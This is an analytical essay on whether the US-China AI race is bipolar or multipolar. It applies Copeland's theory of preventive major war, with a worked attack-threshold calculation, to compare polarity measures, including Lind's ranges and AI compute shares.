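# Is the AI race bipolar or multipolar? Counting the powers, and what the count implies for major war

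## Why the number of great powers changes when major war is likely

The AI race is the competition among companies and governments to build the most capable artificial intelligence systems and gain economic and military strength from them. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, expected the race between the leading AI powers to intensify and singled out the United States and China. The European Union, the United Kingdom, the Gulf states and a few very large companies also have some claim to be counted as powers.

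Political scientists call a system of states bipolar when it has two great powers, or poles, and multipolar when it has three or more. Here, a pole is an actor strong enough to change whether another great power dares to start a war, either by joining the war or by gaining from staying out. Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that a declining great power will start a major war in a multipolar system only if it has a clear military lead, but may do so in a bipolar one even if it is equal to or weaker than its rival. If he is right, the number of poles in the AI race affects when major war is likely.

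AI matters to this argument because it could make states fear decline. One state might seem close to a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. It is deeply uncertain whether AI could ever provide such a lead, but a rival government might act on the fear without waiting to find out. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios for artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad spectrum of tasks. They judged the probability of preventive war to be low in absolute terms, but higher for a war to keep a monopoly on such AI than for a war to stop a rival from getting one. Such a war would be a very large disaster, and the number of great powers is one factor that could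 change its probability.

### Who starts a major war, and why

Copeland studies only major war. Wei Zongyou (2002), in *对大战起源的另一种现实主义解读* ("Another Realist Reading of the Origins of Major War"), gives Copeland's definition as a war of the highest intensity that draws in all the great powers and could eliminate one or more of them. The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 and the Vietnam War do not qualify, regardless of their death tolls, because the first was between two states and the second was regional. Ten conflicts from ancient Greece onwards do qualify, including the Cold War, although the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly.

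A preventive war is a war that a state starts now because it expects to be weaker, and in danger, later. In a pre-emptive war, by contrast, a state strikes because it thinks an enemy is about to attack. A state may start a preventive war even against a rival that is friendly today, because it expects the rival to be much stronger in ten or twenty years and cannot know what the rival's leaders will want by then. A promise of good behaviour does not help much, since no authority stands above states to enforce it. Political scientists call this lack of an enforcer anarchy, a term that does not imply chaos.

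A declining state is a great power that expects its relative power to fall, even if it is the strongest country in the world today.

An older school, which Copeland calls hegemonic stability theory, blames the rising power instead. Its best-known proponents, A. F. K. Organski and Robert Gilpin, held that a dominant power keeps the peace, and that the danger comes when a challenger has nearly caught up and fights for the status and rewards that the old order has denied it. Copeland finds this illogical, because a rising state can get whatever it wants, whether safety or prestige, more easily by waiting until it is stronger. He also argues that the history contradicts the theory. In his account, German leaders held off in both world wars until they saw that Germany was declining, and a declining great power also brought on each of the seven major wars before 1900.

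In his own account, which he calls dynamic differentials theory, Copeland makes three claims. First, the great power most likely to begin a major war is the one that leads in military strength but is declining. Second, the lead it needs depends on the number of great powers. Among several, it must have marked superiority, meaning a clear military lead over each of the others individually. Against a single rival, it can attack when the two are only roughly equal, and sometimes when it ranks second. Third, major war becomes more likely when the state's leaders see its decline as both deep and inevitable. Since a state that ranks second is not dominant, the first claim is best read as the usual case, with two-power systems as the exception. Copeland assumes that states are rational, seek security, and remain unsure of one another's future intentions.

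Whether a decline looks deep and inevitable depends mostly on a state's economic and potential power, which Copeland separates from its military power. Economic power is roughly the size of the economy, and potential power is the population, resources, technology and skills that a state can later turn into economic and military strength. A state has no easy way to recover if it keeps falling behind in its economy, technology and social base, or if it is strong in arms but inferior in everything that will produce arms later. Wei reports that Copeland expects preventive war from states in these two positions. A state that has lost a round of an arms race, or seen a rival gain an ally, can hope to recover, and will usually respond with tough policies or a deliberate crisis but stop short of war.

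Germany before 1914 is the model case. Its leaders believed that from 1904 they had the superior military force. But Russia had far greater potential power and was industrialising quickly, so the balance was shifting in its favour. On Copeland's reading of the German archives, the leadership decided that only an early war could stop this shift. He argues that it spent years preparing for war and finding ways to blame Russia and France, then used the assassination at Sarajevo to start the war it already wanted. Many historians would not accept all of this account, and Wei himself doubts that readers will agree that fear of Russia was the main cause of both world wars.

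### Why several powers raise the bar

An attacker in a multipolar system has to worry about great powers other than its target. Some of them may join the victim, because a state that defeats one great power today will be in a better position to defeat another tomorrow. Copeland cites quantitative work by Jacek Kugler and William Domke, who estimated that Germany was almost as powerful as Britain, Russia and France combined in 1914, and almost twice as strong as France and Britain together in 1939–40. In 1941–42 it matched the Soviet Union on the eastern front while still fighting in the west. Germany lost both wars despite its superiority over each opponent, so a state that was only equal to its main rival would have had no good reason to attack.

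An attacker also has to worry about the powers that stay out of the war. Suppose A attacks B and C stays out. A wins, but it has spent soldiers, weapons and money, and C still has all of its own. A went to war to avoid being threatened by a stronger neighbour, and C is now such a neighbour. The war made sense only if A could win with such small losses, or start so far ahead, that it would still be safe from C at the end.

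With only two great powers, no state is in C's position. Smaller states cannot rescue the victim or overtake an exhausted winner, so the attacker only has to consider how a war with its one opponent would turn out.

Waiting is also less risky for a declining state when there are several powers, because it can look for allies against the state it fears. Copeland takes this argument from classical realists such as Hans Morgenthau. In a two-power system there are no such allies, so a declining state has no alternative if it cannot keep up in an arms race on its own.

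### The attack threshold as a calculation

A simple calculation illustrates how the two thresholds differ. It uses Copeland's decision rule but is not his own formula. Wikisum's *Copeland*, a set of old student notes whose archivist does not vouch for their accuracy, quotes the rule from the book: the declining state picks the option with the highest "expected probability of survival". The calculation therefore needs one probability of survival for war and another for waiting.

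Let p be the chance of defeating the main rival. Let q be the chance that the victor is then safe from the remaining powers. Let w be the chance of surviving by waiting. If a state that loses the war does not survive, and a state that wins survives only if the others then leave it alone, its chance of surviving through war is p × q. It attacks if

p × q > w, which is the same as p > w / q.

The right-hand side, w / q, is the attack threshold, the chance of defeating the main rival above which war looks safer than waiting. Suppose w is 0.45, meaning the declining state thinks its prospects under peace are slightly worse than even. With two powers, the winner has no other power left to fear, so q is 1 and the threshold is 0.45. With several powers, if q is 0.7, the threshold rises to 0.45 / 0.7, or about 0.64.

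A state exactly as strong as its rival has a p of about 0.5. In the two-power system it attacks, because 0.5 is more than 0.45, and it would attack even if it were slightly weaker, with a p of 0.46. In the system of several powers, war is worth only 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 to it, which is worse than waiting, so it stays at peace. For any state whose p is between 0.45 and 0.64, whether it fights depends only on the number of poles.

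The number w matters most here and is the hardest to know. The table shows how the thresholds change as waiting becomes safer.

| Chance of surviving by waiting (w) | Attack threshold with two powers (q = 1) | Attack threshold with several powers (q = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | No p is high enough |

In the bottom row, the presence of other powers rules out a preventive war. When waiting offers a better chance than q, even certain victory over the main rival would not justify attacking. In the top row, a state that gives itself only a 30% chance under peace will attack as an equal even when there are several powers, because it needs only a 43% chance of victory and an equal has 50%. In this arithmetic, with q at 0.7, Copeland's requirement of marked superiority holds only while w stays above 0.35. Copeland does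 say that deep and inevitable decline raises the danger in any system, and the top row illustrates one reason. A government that expected a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI would be in roughly the position the top row describes.

The coalition problem lowers p, the attacker's chance of winning, and leaves q unchanged. If a third power would fight beside the rival, an evenly matched attacker has a p below 0.5 and needs a good deal more military strength to get back to 0.5, let alone to reach 0.64. Allies can also raise the threshold itself. If finding partners lifts w, the declining state's chance under peace, from 0.45 to 0.55, the threshold among several powers rises from 0.64 to 0.79. The base figures therefore probably understate the gap that Copeland has in mind.

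They also simplify what waiting means. In Copeland's scheme a declining state has five options: war, a provoked crisis, deterrence, doing nothing and reassurance of the rival. w has to stand for the best of the other four besides war. A crisis can escalate into the war that both sides hoped to avoid, and that risk also lowers w. Copeland has continued to work on this trade-off in his later books under the name "dynamic realism". Responsible Statecraft, a foreign-policy magazine, describes it as an account of states that have to balance the risk of setting off a spiral of misunderstanding against the risk of doing too little to build up their power.

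Using q = 0.7 for every system of three or more powers is another simplification, because three may be a special case. Motin (2024) argues in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* that three-power systems are more warlike than either bipolar or larger multipolar ones.

### What the two-power cases can bear

Copeland supports the lower threshold with four cases. He counts three great bipolar rivalries before the modern age: Sparta and Athens, Carthage and Rome, and France and the Habsburgs (the dynasty that ruled Spain and much of central Europe in the sixteenth century). In each, war came when the two sides were essentially equal. The fourth case, the Cold War, produced no major war, but Copeland finds the same pattern in its early crises, where the state that foresaw its own decline began each dangerous period.

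Copeland's three two-power cases are strong enough to refute the view that a balance of power between two great powers is sufficient for peace, since one clear counterexample would do that. But they don't show how often war breaks out under such a balance, because all three are conflicts and the list doesn't include cases where a declining state chose not to attack an equal rival. Three wars would be a rate of 100 percent if a declining state in a two-power system had faced an equal rival only three times in history, but 10 percent if that had happened thirty times.

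The classification is also open to dispute. Persian money paid for much of the fleet with which Sparta finally beat Athens, so the Greek system arguably had a third pole. Counting Persia would move one of Copeland's three wars into the multipolar column, which would weaken his evidence because he has so few cases. The same problem will come up with AI, where the count depends on whether a third actor is big enough to be a pole.

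The evidence is also old. The most recent of the three wars ended in the 1550s, and the only case on the list involving nuclear weapons is the only one without a war.

Comparing the number of wars under each system does not settle much either. Wei lists four multipolar wars before 1900 (the Thirty Years' War, the wars of Louis XIV, the Seven Years' War and the Napoleonic Wars), and the two world wars make six, twice the number of bipolar wars. But Copeland treats Europe as multipolar from 1556 on, so those six wars had roughly four centuries in which to occur. He argues that the attacker in each was a declining state with marked military superiority, as his theory requires.

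Political scientists received Copeland's book warmly. The American Political Science Association's reviewer, in a 2001 notice also titled *The Origins of Major War*, thought his diagnosis substantially correct and credited him with an explanation and "some evidence". That seems about right. The lower threshold for two powers is a well-reasoned deduction with a few supporting cases, and the reasoning deserves more weight than the cases.

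### The case that two powers are safer

Many scholars of international politics have believed that two great powers are less likely to fight a major war than several. Neorealists hold this view, and they explain war by the structure of the international system, meaning anarchy and the number of great powers. Kenneth Waltz, who founded the school, made the argument many times, and in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988) he emphasized what governments can and cannot see.

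Waltz argued that with five great powers, each depends on allies who share only some of its interests and may leave. When two alliances are closely matched, no member can risk losing a partner, so the weakest or most reckless partner sets policy for its whole side. In his reading of 1914, Germany had to follow if Austria-Hungary marched, because Austria-Hungary's collapse would have left Germany alone in the middle of Europe. Russia likewise had to follow if France marched. Political scientists call this chain-ganging, after prisoners shackled together. In 1956, when there were only two great powers, Britain and France attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal. The United States could disown both of its main allies, and put one of them under heavy financial pressure, because its security did not depend on theirs.

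When there are several great powers, it is also unclear which of them should resist an aggressor. Each may hope that another will do it, and the aggressor may hope that nobody will. Waltz thought that Germany's leaders had gambled on this before both world wars. When there are only two great powers, neither can leave the job to another. Neville Chamberlain could describe Czechoslovakia as a faraway quarrel in 1938, but President Truman could not say the same of Korea in 1950, since any gain for the Soviet Union counted as a loss for the United States. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, Waltz added that the more great powers there are, the harder it is for each to estimate the others' strength and how well their coalitions would hold together.

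Waltz did admit that two powers tend to overreact because they watch each other so closely. But he thought overreaction leads at worst to unnecessary weapons and perhaps a limited war, while miscalculation can lead to war between the great powers. He therefore preferred the two-power system, where overreaction is the more likely error. Copeland, summarising the neorealist case, adds that a state with a single great rival is less inclined to neglect its own military spending and let that rival get far ahead.

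Copeland and Waltz are largely talking about different wars. Waltz worries about a war that nobody quite chose, which grows out of entangled allies and misread signals, while Copeland worries about a war that one government starts deliberately. The clarity of a two-power world protects against Waltz's kind of war but does not prevent a deliberate attack. If anything, it helps the attacker, who knows which state it has to defeat and that no third power will interfere.

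Waltz compares systems by their number of great powers, which can stay the same for decades. Copeland objects that such a theory cannot explain why a two-power system that has been peaceful for thirty years would go to war in the thirty-first. He argues that the missing variable is the trend in relative power. The two arguments are compatible, since a two-power system may be safer than a five-power one while relative strength is steady, but may become the most dangerous arrangement if one power is declining fast.

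Waltz's dangers make it riskier to wait in a multipolar system, since a state that waits may still be drawn into someone else's war. In the rough calculation above, they lower w, the declining state's chance of surviving in peace. For the threshold among several powers to fall from 0.64 to the two-power figure of 0.45, w would have to drop from 0.45 to about 0.32. Entanglement and misjudgement would have to remove almost a third of that chance, which is a lot, though anyone who reads 1914 as Waltz does might find it believable. The calculation also leaves out wars that begin by accident, so a complete comparison would have to add them separately.

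The debate therefore depends heavily on how the First World War is interpreted. If Germany stumbled into the war behind Austria-Hungary, it is the best example of the danger of having many great powers. If Germany planned the war out of fear of Russia, it is an example of a declining state that waited until it had marked superiority, as Copeland says such a state must when there are several great powers. Historians have argued for a century over which account is right, and political scientists are unlikely to settle the question.

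Waltz found it difficult to believe that bipolarity alone had kept the United States and the Soviet Union from going to war after 1945, given their deep distrust of each other and their many crises. He gave much of the credit to nuclear weapons. A state without nuclear rivals can sensibly attack if it thinks it will probably win, but a state facing a nuclear-armed rival has to be sure, because even a possibility of retaliation puts everything at risk. Waltz concluded that the probability of major war among nuclear-armed states approaches zero.

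In the calculation, nuclear weapons push p towards zero if defeating a rival also means surviving its retaliation. No state then comes near a threshold of either 0.45 or 0.64, so the difference between them hardly matters. Waltz added, however, that this holds only as long as no state can acquire the ability to disarm another in a first strike. If leaders came to believe that advanced AI could give a state that ability, p would no longer be negligible for the state that had it, w would fall for the state without it, and the number of poles would matter again.

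## Choosing a test for who counts as a great power

Scholars looking at the same armies and economies count one, two or three great powers today because they disagree about which kind of strength matters and how much of it a state needs. AI makes the count harder because the states that lead in AI are not quite the same as those that lead in arms.

### Arms or AI

In Copeland's theory, an attacker must have a military lead. Economic and potential power matter because they shape how leaders expect the military balance to change.

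For now, AI counts mainly as economic and potential power. A better model can make a country's firms more productive, attract investment and give its engineers experience. It changes the likely result of a war only after armed forces and intelligence services have put it to use, which takes time. A rival's lead in AI is therefore mostly evidence about the balance of power in five or ten years. In the rough calculation above, that lead lowers w, the chance of surviving by waiting. But q, the chance that a victor is safe from the remaining powers, depends on who else can fight now.

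Counting great powers by economic strength would have been badly misleading in the 1930s. *Polarity in the Context of U.S.-China Competition* (2023), an article that defends counting by military power, reports that in 1937 the United States had 35% of world manufacturing, the Soviet Union about 14%, Germany 11% and Japan 3.5%. By that measure the United States stood almost alone, yet scholars regard the period as multipolar. Germany started the fighting in Europe, and Japan started it in the Pacific by attacking a country with ten times its share of world manufacturing. The article also accepts that military power does not last without an economy to support it, and its main example is the Soviet collapse.

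The distinction could disappear if AI strength turned into military strength very quickly. A state whose AI let it disarm a nuclear rival would be the strongest military power whatever the size of its army, and the AI leaders would then be the poles. No state has shown that it can do this, so for now it is better to classify actors by each kind of strength separately.

| Position | Actors | Likely effect on a decision for war now |
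|---|---|---|
| Strong in arms and in frontier AI | United States, China | Could start a major war or be the target of one |
| Strong in arms, weak in frontier AI | Russia | Could join a war or threaten its winner, but has little influence on who leads in AI |
| Strong in some part of AI, weak in arms | Candidates include the EU, the UK, the Gulf states and the largest AI companies | Could speed up or slow down a great power's rise, but could do little of the fighting |
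| Weak in both | Most other states | Little |

"Weak" here means weak compared with the United States and China, so the label can apply even to Britain, which has nuclear weapons and a capable navy. The table is also based on the assumption that a war would be fairly short. In a long one, a supplier of chips or money might matter as much as a medium-sized army.

### A working test

In Copeland's theory, other powers restrain an attacker because they may join the victim or threaten an exhausted winner. An actor should count as a pole if it could do either well enough to change the attacker's decision. If it is too weak for that, the attacker's calculation is the same as it would be with only two powers, so the actor should not count, however rich or inventive it is. This test is inferred from Copeland's reasoning and is not his own definition. It is also narrower than what most people mean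 by a great power.

We can use the earlier numbers to estimate roughly how strong such an actor has to be. The evenly matched state, whose chance of winning, p, is 0.5 and whose w is 0.45, attacks when it has nobody else to fear. A third actor that stays neutral prevents the attack only if q is below 0.9, meaning that the winner would have more than a one-in-ten chance of falling to that actor afterwards. A third actor that would join the rival prevents the attack if it brings p below 0.45. Smaller effects can also combine to prevent an attack. If p is 0.48 and q is 0.93, war is worth a little under 0.45, so the state stays at peace.

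The strength needed to deter an attacker rises with the attacker's own. A state with a p of 0.8 would attack unless q fell below about 0.56. A state almost indifferent between war and peace might give up its plan because of one small neighbour, which nobody would want to call a great power. The test therefore needs a standard case. The natural choice is an attacker about as strong as its main rival, because Copeland expects two-power and multipolar systems to differ in that case.

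A one-in-ten risk is a higher bar than it may sound, because the risk is to the winner's survival as a great power. A neighbour that could only take some islands or insist on better trade terms would not pass.

Two other accounts of great powers come close to this one. John Mearsheimer, whose definition *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* adopts, requires a state to be able to put up a serious fight in an all-out conventional war against the strongest state. It need not win, but it must have a reasonable prospect of leaving the stronger side badly weakened. In the nuclear age it also needs nuclear weapons that would survive an attack. Mearsheimer's test requires a state to fight alone, whereas a third power in Copeland's theory may only have to add its forces to a war between others, so the working test is a little easier to pass. *The Myth of Multipolarity* (Brooks and Wohlforth 2023) describes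 the effect of such an addition before 1945, when gaining or losing one great power as an ally could upset the balance overnight and mattered far more than anything a state could do in the short run to build up its own strength.

A pole also has to make its own decisions. If a state would certainly follow its patron into war, an attacker can count the two countries' forces together from the start. If the state might refuse, the attacker has to consider its government's decision separately.

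No government can look up p or q for a real war, so counting poles requires a measurable proxy for them.

### Lind's historical bar

In *Back to Bipolarity*, Lind (2024), a political scientist at Dartmouth College, based her threshold for a great power on historical cases. She used a list of great powers from 1820 to 1990 on which historians and political scientists largely agree, and took Britain as the leading state in the nineteenth century and the United States in the twentieth. She expressed each great power's strength in each decade as a percentage of the leader's, which gave 76 observations for economic strength and 92 for military strength. The middle half of these observations is her "normal range" for a great power.

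She also tested how well each measure separated the countries on the list from the others. GDP did this well, and so did GDP multiplied by GDP per head, which gives weight to wealth as well as size. Military spending separated the groups clearly, with great powers normally spending 23 to 105% as much as the leader and middle powers 2 to 13%. GDP per head failed, because many small countries are rich and some great powers have been poor. Soviet GDP per head never rose above 37% of the American figure, yet Soviet scientists led the world in several fields early in the Cold War, because the government paid for their work by depriving its people of ordinary goods.

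The table compares China and the Soviet Union with Lind's ranges. All figures are percentages of the leading state's level, and China's are for 2023.

| Measure | Normal range | Median | China | Soviet Union at its peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 17–45 | 27 | 130 | 44 |
| GDP × GDP per head | 8–28 | 15 | 36 | 16 |
| Military spending | 23–105 | 48 | 32 | 100 |

Lind's article also gives 37% for peak Soviet GDP in one place. That is probably a slip, since multiplying 44% for GDP by 37% for GDP per head gives the 16% in the table.

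Her main conclusion is that great powers have rarely been close to equal. A typical one had about a quarter of the leader's GDP and still competed fiercely with it, so China does not have to overtake the United States to count as one. China's GDP is 130% of America's when adjusted for lower Chinese prices, but smaller than America's at market exchange rates. Even half of 130% would be well above the normal range for a great power.

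China is weakest on military spending, where it is below the median. But it spends only about 2% of its GDP on its armed forces, while the Soviet Union spent up to 14%, so it could spend much more. Official figures probably also understate what it already buys, because it pays its soldiers and many other costs in its own currency.

No country other than the United States and China meets both the economic and the military thresholds. Germany and Japan are above the great-power median economically, but they spend only 7% and 5% of what the United States spends on defence. India is close to the economic threshold but far below the military one. In "The Multipolar Mirage" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025), Lind repeated the conclusion that the United States and China are the only great powers and that the world is bipolar.

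Her method is better than arguing from impressions, but its cut-off is the lower end of a range that covers only the middle half of past cases, so a quarter of them fall below it. That is about 19 of the 76 economic observations, all of countries that scholars accept as great powers. Since a state has to pass on both economic and military measures, at least a quarter of the historical cases would fail the test. Passing is strong evidence that a country is a great power, but failing is weaker evidence that it isn't.

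Lind lists six great powers for 1950 to 1990 (the United States, the Soviet Union, China, France, Germany and Britain), but she calls the period bipolar because she also uses a stricter category, the superpower. A superpower has some of the greatest capabilities in the world and a large lead over the next state down. This category is closer to the working test. France and Britain were important countries in 1960, but neither could have saved the loser of a war between the superpowers or overtaken the winner. On Lind's figures, both categories contain two states today.

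### Other cut-offs, other counts

Waltz ranked states by their combined score on population, territory, wealth, military strength and other capabilities, but did not say how to weight them. *Polarity in the Context of U.S.-China Competition* objects that such a ranking cannot place a state that scores high on some items and low on others, such as one that is rich but poorly armed. In AI, states usually have mixed scores like this, so Waltz's ranking is hard to apply.

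Randall Schweller, who wrote the standard study of three-power systems, set a cut-off relative to the strongest state and counted three poles on the eve of the Second World War. Commentators usually describe the cut-off as half the strongest state's military capability. Spending is only a stand-in for capability, but by that measure the rule is demanding. The median great power in Lind's data spent 48% of what the leader spent, so more than half of her historical cases would fail. China, at 32%, would also fail, leaving the United States as the only pole. The Soviet Union at its peak would pass easily.

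Others also count only one great power, using military reach as the test. *Polarity in the Context of U.S.-China Competition* borrows MIT political scientist Barry Posen's idea of command of the commons, meaning military control of the sea, air and space that no state owns. Because only the United States can project force all over the world, the article concludes that the system is still unipolar and that China's rise is mostly a regional matter. Brooks and Wohlforth accept that the United States and China are the only plausible great powers, but they think the American lead in technology is too large for China to be a peer.

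Lind makes the good point that the Soviet Union could not have won an air battle over the Mediterranean or a surface battle in the Atlantic, so by this standard the Cold War was unipolar too, and almost nobody thinks it was. A state can be strong enough to fight a terrible war near home without being able to send its navy everywhere. Joshua Shifrinson, in a reply to Brooks and Wohlforth on the Cato Institute's website, calls unipolarity "an artifact of the past", and Toft (2025), in *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity*, also sees it giving way to a world with two great powers, the United States and China.

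| Rule | Poles today |
|---|---|
| Lind's historical range | United States, China |
| Half the leader's military spending | United States |
| Command of the sea, air and space worldwide | United States |
| Large forces, a nuclear arsenal that would survive attack, and an independent arms industry | United States, China, Russia |

The last rule comes from Motin, who uses it in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* to count three great powers, as several other scholars do.

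For the purposes of Copeland's theory, the case for counting China as a great power is very strong, while Russia is harder to classify. China is the state that the United States would have to defeat in a major war, and its inability to command the Atlantic would matter little to a government deciding whether to fight it.

### Whether Russia counts

On Lind's measures, Russia is at the low end of the normal range for GDP × GDP per head and below it for military spending and number of soldiers. She adds that Russia has failed to defeat Ukraine, which is not a great power. In her 2025 essay, she says that a great power would have defeated Ukraine and threatened to dominate western Europe.

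Neither argument settles whether Russia is a great power. Russia also pays its soldiers in its own currency, so its spending looks smaller in dollars than it is, as China's does. And great powers sometimes lose to weaker states. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, and in both wars, as in Ukraine, a rival great power armed the weaker side. Still, the war in Ukraine is good evidence that Russia's conventional army is much weaker than people thought before 2022.

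Motin counts Russia because it has a very large nuclear arsenal and can supply its forces without foreign help. He does not think a pole has to be strong in every area, and points to Austria-Hungary and Italy, which everyone treated as great powers although their industries lagged. But he is strict about nuclear weapons, and leaves China out of the Cold War count because its arsenal might not have survived a first strike. The list of great powers that Lind uses for the same years includes China.

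Lind holds that nuclear weapons strengthen a country's defence but are not enough to make it a great power. The working test partly supports her. An arsenal protects its owner very well, but to restrain an attacker, a third power must be able to help the victim or endanger the winner. Russia could threaten to destroy a weakened American or Chinese victor, but the threat would be hard to carry out if the victor still had enough nuclear weapons to retaliate. It would be much more serious if the war had used up the victor's arsenal.

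The answer also depends on who is thinking of attacking. Russia has a long land border with China and close relations with its government. An American president considering a preventive war against China would have to allow for Russia joining in, or for a second crisis in Europe while American forces were in Asia. A Chinese leader considering war with the United States would have much less to fear from Russia, at least while the Russian and Chinese governments remain friendly. Under the working test, Russia could therefore count as a pole when the United States is the potential attacker but hardly matter when China is.

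It seems best to treat the United States and China as clear poles and Russia as a doubtful one, and to check whether a conclusion changes when Russia is included. There is less doubt in frontier AI, where Russia is not a serious competitor. Lind cites several studies that identify the United States and China as the two leaders in AI and other new technologies.

### The effective number of poles

All of these rules put a state either in or out. A different approach is to calculate an effective number of poles from the shares of power that states hold:

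N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Here s₁ is the first state's share of the total, s₂ the second state's, and so on. Political scientists use the same formula to count parties in a parliament, and economists use the sum of the squared shares to measure market concentration. Two states with half each give 1 / (0.25 + 0.25), which is 2. Three states with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% give 1 / (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or about 2.6, which fairly describes two large powers and a smaller third.

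On Lind's figures for the United States and China alone, N is about 1.97 by GDP but only 1.58 by military spending. For the United States and the Soviet Union, N was 1.74 at peak Soviet GDP. That system is generally called bipolar, so a value somewhat below 2 is no reason to deny that there are two poles.

The formula is useful for following a trend, but it is a poor guide to war because it doesn't show which states could stop an attacker. Suppose one state has two-thirds of all military power and two others have a sixth each. N is exactly 2, the same as for two equal rivals. But the large state is four times as strong as either of the others, so it has the marked superiority that Copeland requires in a multipolar system, which neither of two equal rivals has. Small states can also inflate N. Two powers with 35% each and six countries with 5% each give an N of about 3.8, even if none of the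 six could affect a war between the two.

### Blocs, forecasts and beliefs

Counting an alliance as one pole is a common mistake. In 1914 Europe had two tight alliances of roughly equal strength, and some hegemonic stability theorists made that equality part of their theory. Copeland reports that Organski and Kugler found that both world wars began after Germany had overtaken Britain alone, but before Germany's coalition had overtaken the opposing one. In a statistical study, Woosang Kim found major wars at points of equality only when he included allies' strength.

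If each alliance in 1914 is a pole, the First World War was a bipolar war between equals, which supports Copeland's lower threshold. If each state is a pole, it was a multipolar war started by a state with marked superiority, which supports his higher one. The same war cannot be evidence for both. In *The Origins of Major War*, Copeland compares states "taken individually". This makes sense because allies can leave, hesitate or make a separate peace, which is why an attacker might hope to split them. An ally's likely contribution should be included in p, but whether the ally is a separate pole depends on its own strength and freedom to choose.

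The same applies to AI. Adding Japanese, Dutch and British capabilities to the American total may be reasonable when estimating how an AI race will go, but the four countries still have separate governments.

Another mistake is to count future powers as current ones. In the 1980s many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States. Japan's score on GDP × GDP per head in 1980 was 32% of the American one, above the normal range for great powers, but its military spending was only 6% of America's, and it never became a military great power. In announcing *Back to Bipolarity*, Lind wrote that the system would probably stay bipolar for some time and that India's rise was most likely to change it. If she is right, India is a reason to expect a different count later, but it could not rescue the loser of a major war this year.

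Forecasts matter in Copeland's theory because fear of decline is the whole motive for preventive war, but they belong in w, which concerns what happens if the state waits. A forecast that a third power will arise can raise w by giving a declining state hope of a future ally. The present count of powers belongs in q. Expected mobilisation is a partial exception to the rule that forecasts belong in w, because in a war lasting several years Germany or Japan might have time to turn its wealth into arms. An attacker who expected a quick victory would give that little weight.

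Finally, leaders act on the count they believe, which may be wrong. Zala (2013), in *Rethinking Polarity for the Twenty-first Century*, argues that different actors can see different numbers of great powers, and proposes redefining polarity as the number of states that others regard as great powers. *Polarity in the Context of U.S.-China Competition* rejects this approach because nobody has said how to measure prestige. It also reports Goedele De Keersmaeker's complaint that people choose their counts to suit national interests. Most people who think the world is unipolar are American, while those who think it is multipolar live all over the world.

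We can accept Zala's point without his definition. Beliefs about the number of poles help to explain whether a government attacks, but actual strength does more to determine what happens next. If the evenly matched state in the earlier example attacks because it believes it has only one rival, when there is in fact a third power, it starts a disastrous war by undercounting. With q at 0.7, its real chance of surviving is 0.35 instead of 0.5. A state that wrongly believes there is a third power stays at peace when war would have served its narrow interests, so undercounting is much more dangerous than overcounting.

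Rivals can also count the powers differently. Suppose Chinese leaders consider Russia a pole and American leaders do not. The Chinese leaders might assume that fear of Russia would keep the United States from attacking, and so take more risks in a crisis. But the American leaders would be using the lower threshold for attacking. The Chinese government would need to know how Washington counts, as well as how many powers there are.

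## Measuring AI power and doing the count

Most people who have counted the poles in AI have found two. In a 2019 article, James Johnson asked whether rivalry between the United States and China would produce a bipolar or a multipolar world order. He focused mainly on perceptions, especially why Washington saw China's progress in AI with military uses as a threat to its own head start.

In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, Adam Segal calls the AI world "currently bipolar". He cites two measures. The United States produced 40 notable AI models in 2024, against 15 for China and three for Europe. In May 2025 it also had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance, against China's 15%. GPUs are the chips that do most AI work, and a cluster is a large group of them working together.

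*The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, predicts "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which American firms would keep the best models and most of the compute, while Chinese firms would spread cheaper models around the world and put AI into machines and factories. Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (2026) describes the AI world as "increasingly bipolar" because the American and Chinese governments are making it harder for other countries to combine technology from both. It also cites Diane Coyle, a professor of public policy at Cambridge, who thinks countries in Europe and the Gulf can keep AI more multipolar by joining neither camp.

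Segal's two figures give different counts. China had 38% as many notable models as the United States, but only 20% as much cluster performance. The effective number of poles (one divided by the sum of the squared shares) is about 1.8 for his three model counts and about 1.4, closer to one pole than to two, for the two cluster shares.

### Compute

AI compute is a popular measure because developers need huge numbers of chips to train a frontier model, and researchers can estimate chip numbers more easily than skill. Segal's shares match those in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which also found that Britain, Germany and Japan, once leaders in supercomputing, now play marginal roles. Many later figures are copies of these shares. *The AI Weekly* (2026), from the Japanese bank MUFG, presents the same two shares as estimates for 2025–26 and gives the EU less than 5%. Federal Reserve staff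 (2026) treat the Chinese data as a lower bound, because the data cover only verified systems and China discloses little.

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, published a newer estimate in *Geopolitics of AI* in October 2026. Using customs records to trace where chips went, it estimated that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. On these figures, China has 14% as much compute as the United States, and the effective number for the two countries is 1.3. In Lind's historical data, a great power normally had at least 17% of the leader's GDP and 23% of its military spending. Compute differs from both measures, but 14% would be below both thresholds.

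Including the other 18% of the world's compute raises the effective number from 1.3 to 1.9 if that compute is spread among many small countries, even though China's compute is unchanged. The effective numbers below therefore cover only the actors that each source lists.

A country's compute is also a poor guide to the quality of its models. Epoch AI estimates that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used about 120 times as many calculations to train Grok 4 as the Chinese company Moonshot AI used to train Kimi K2 Thinking. Yet on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, Grok 4 got 147.4 and Kimi K2 Thinking got 145.1. Epoch labels its compute estimate for Grok 4 speculative, and the comparison favors Moonshot because it released its model four months later, but these caveats are unlikely to account for a 120-fold difference.

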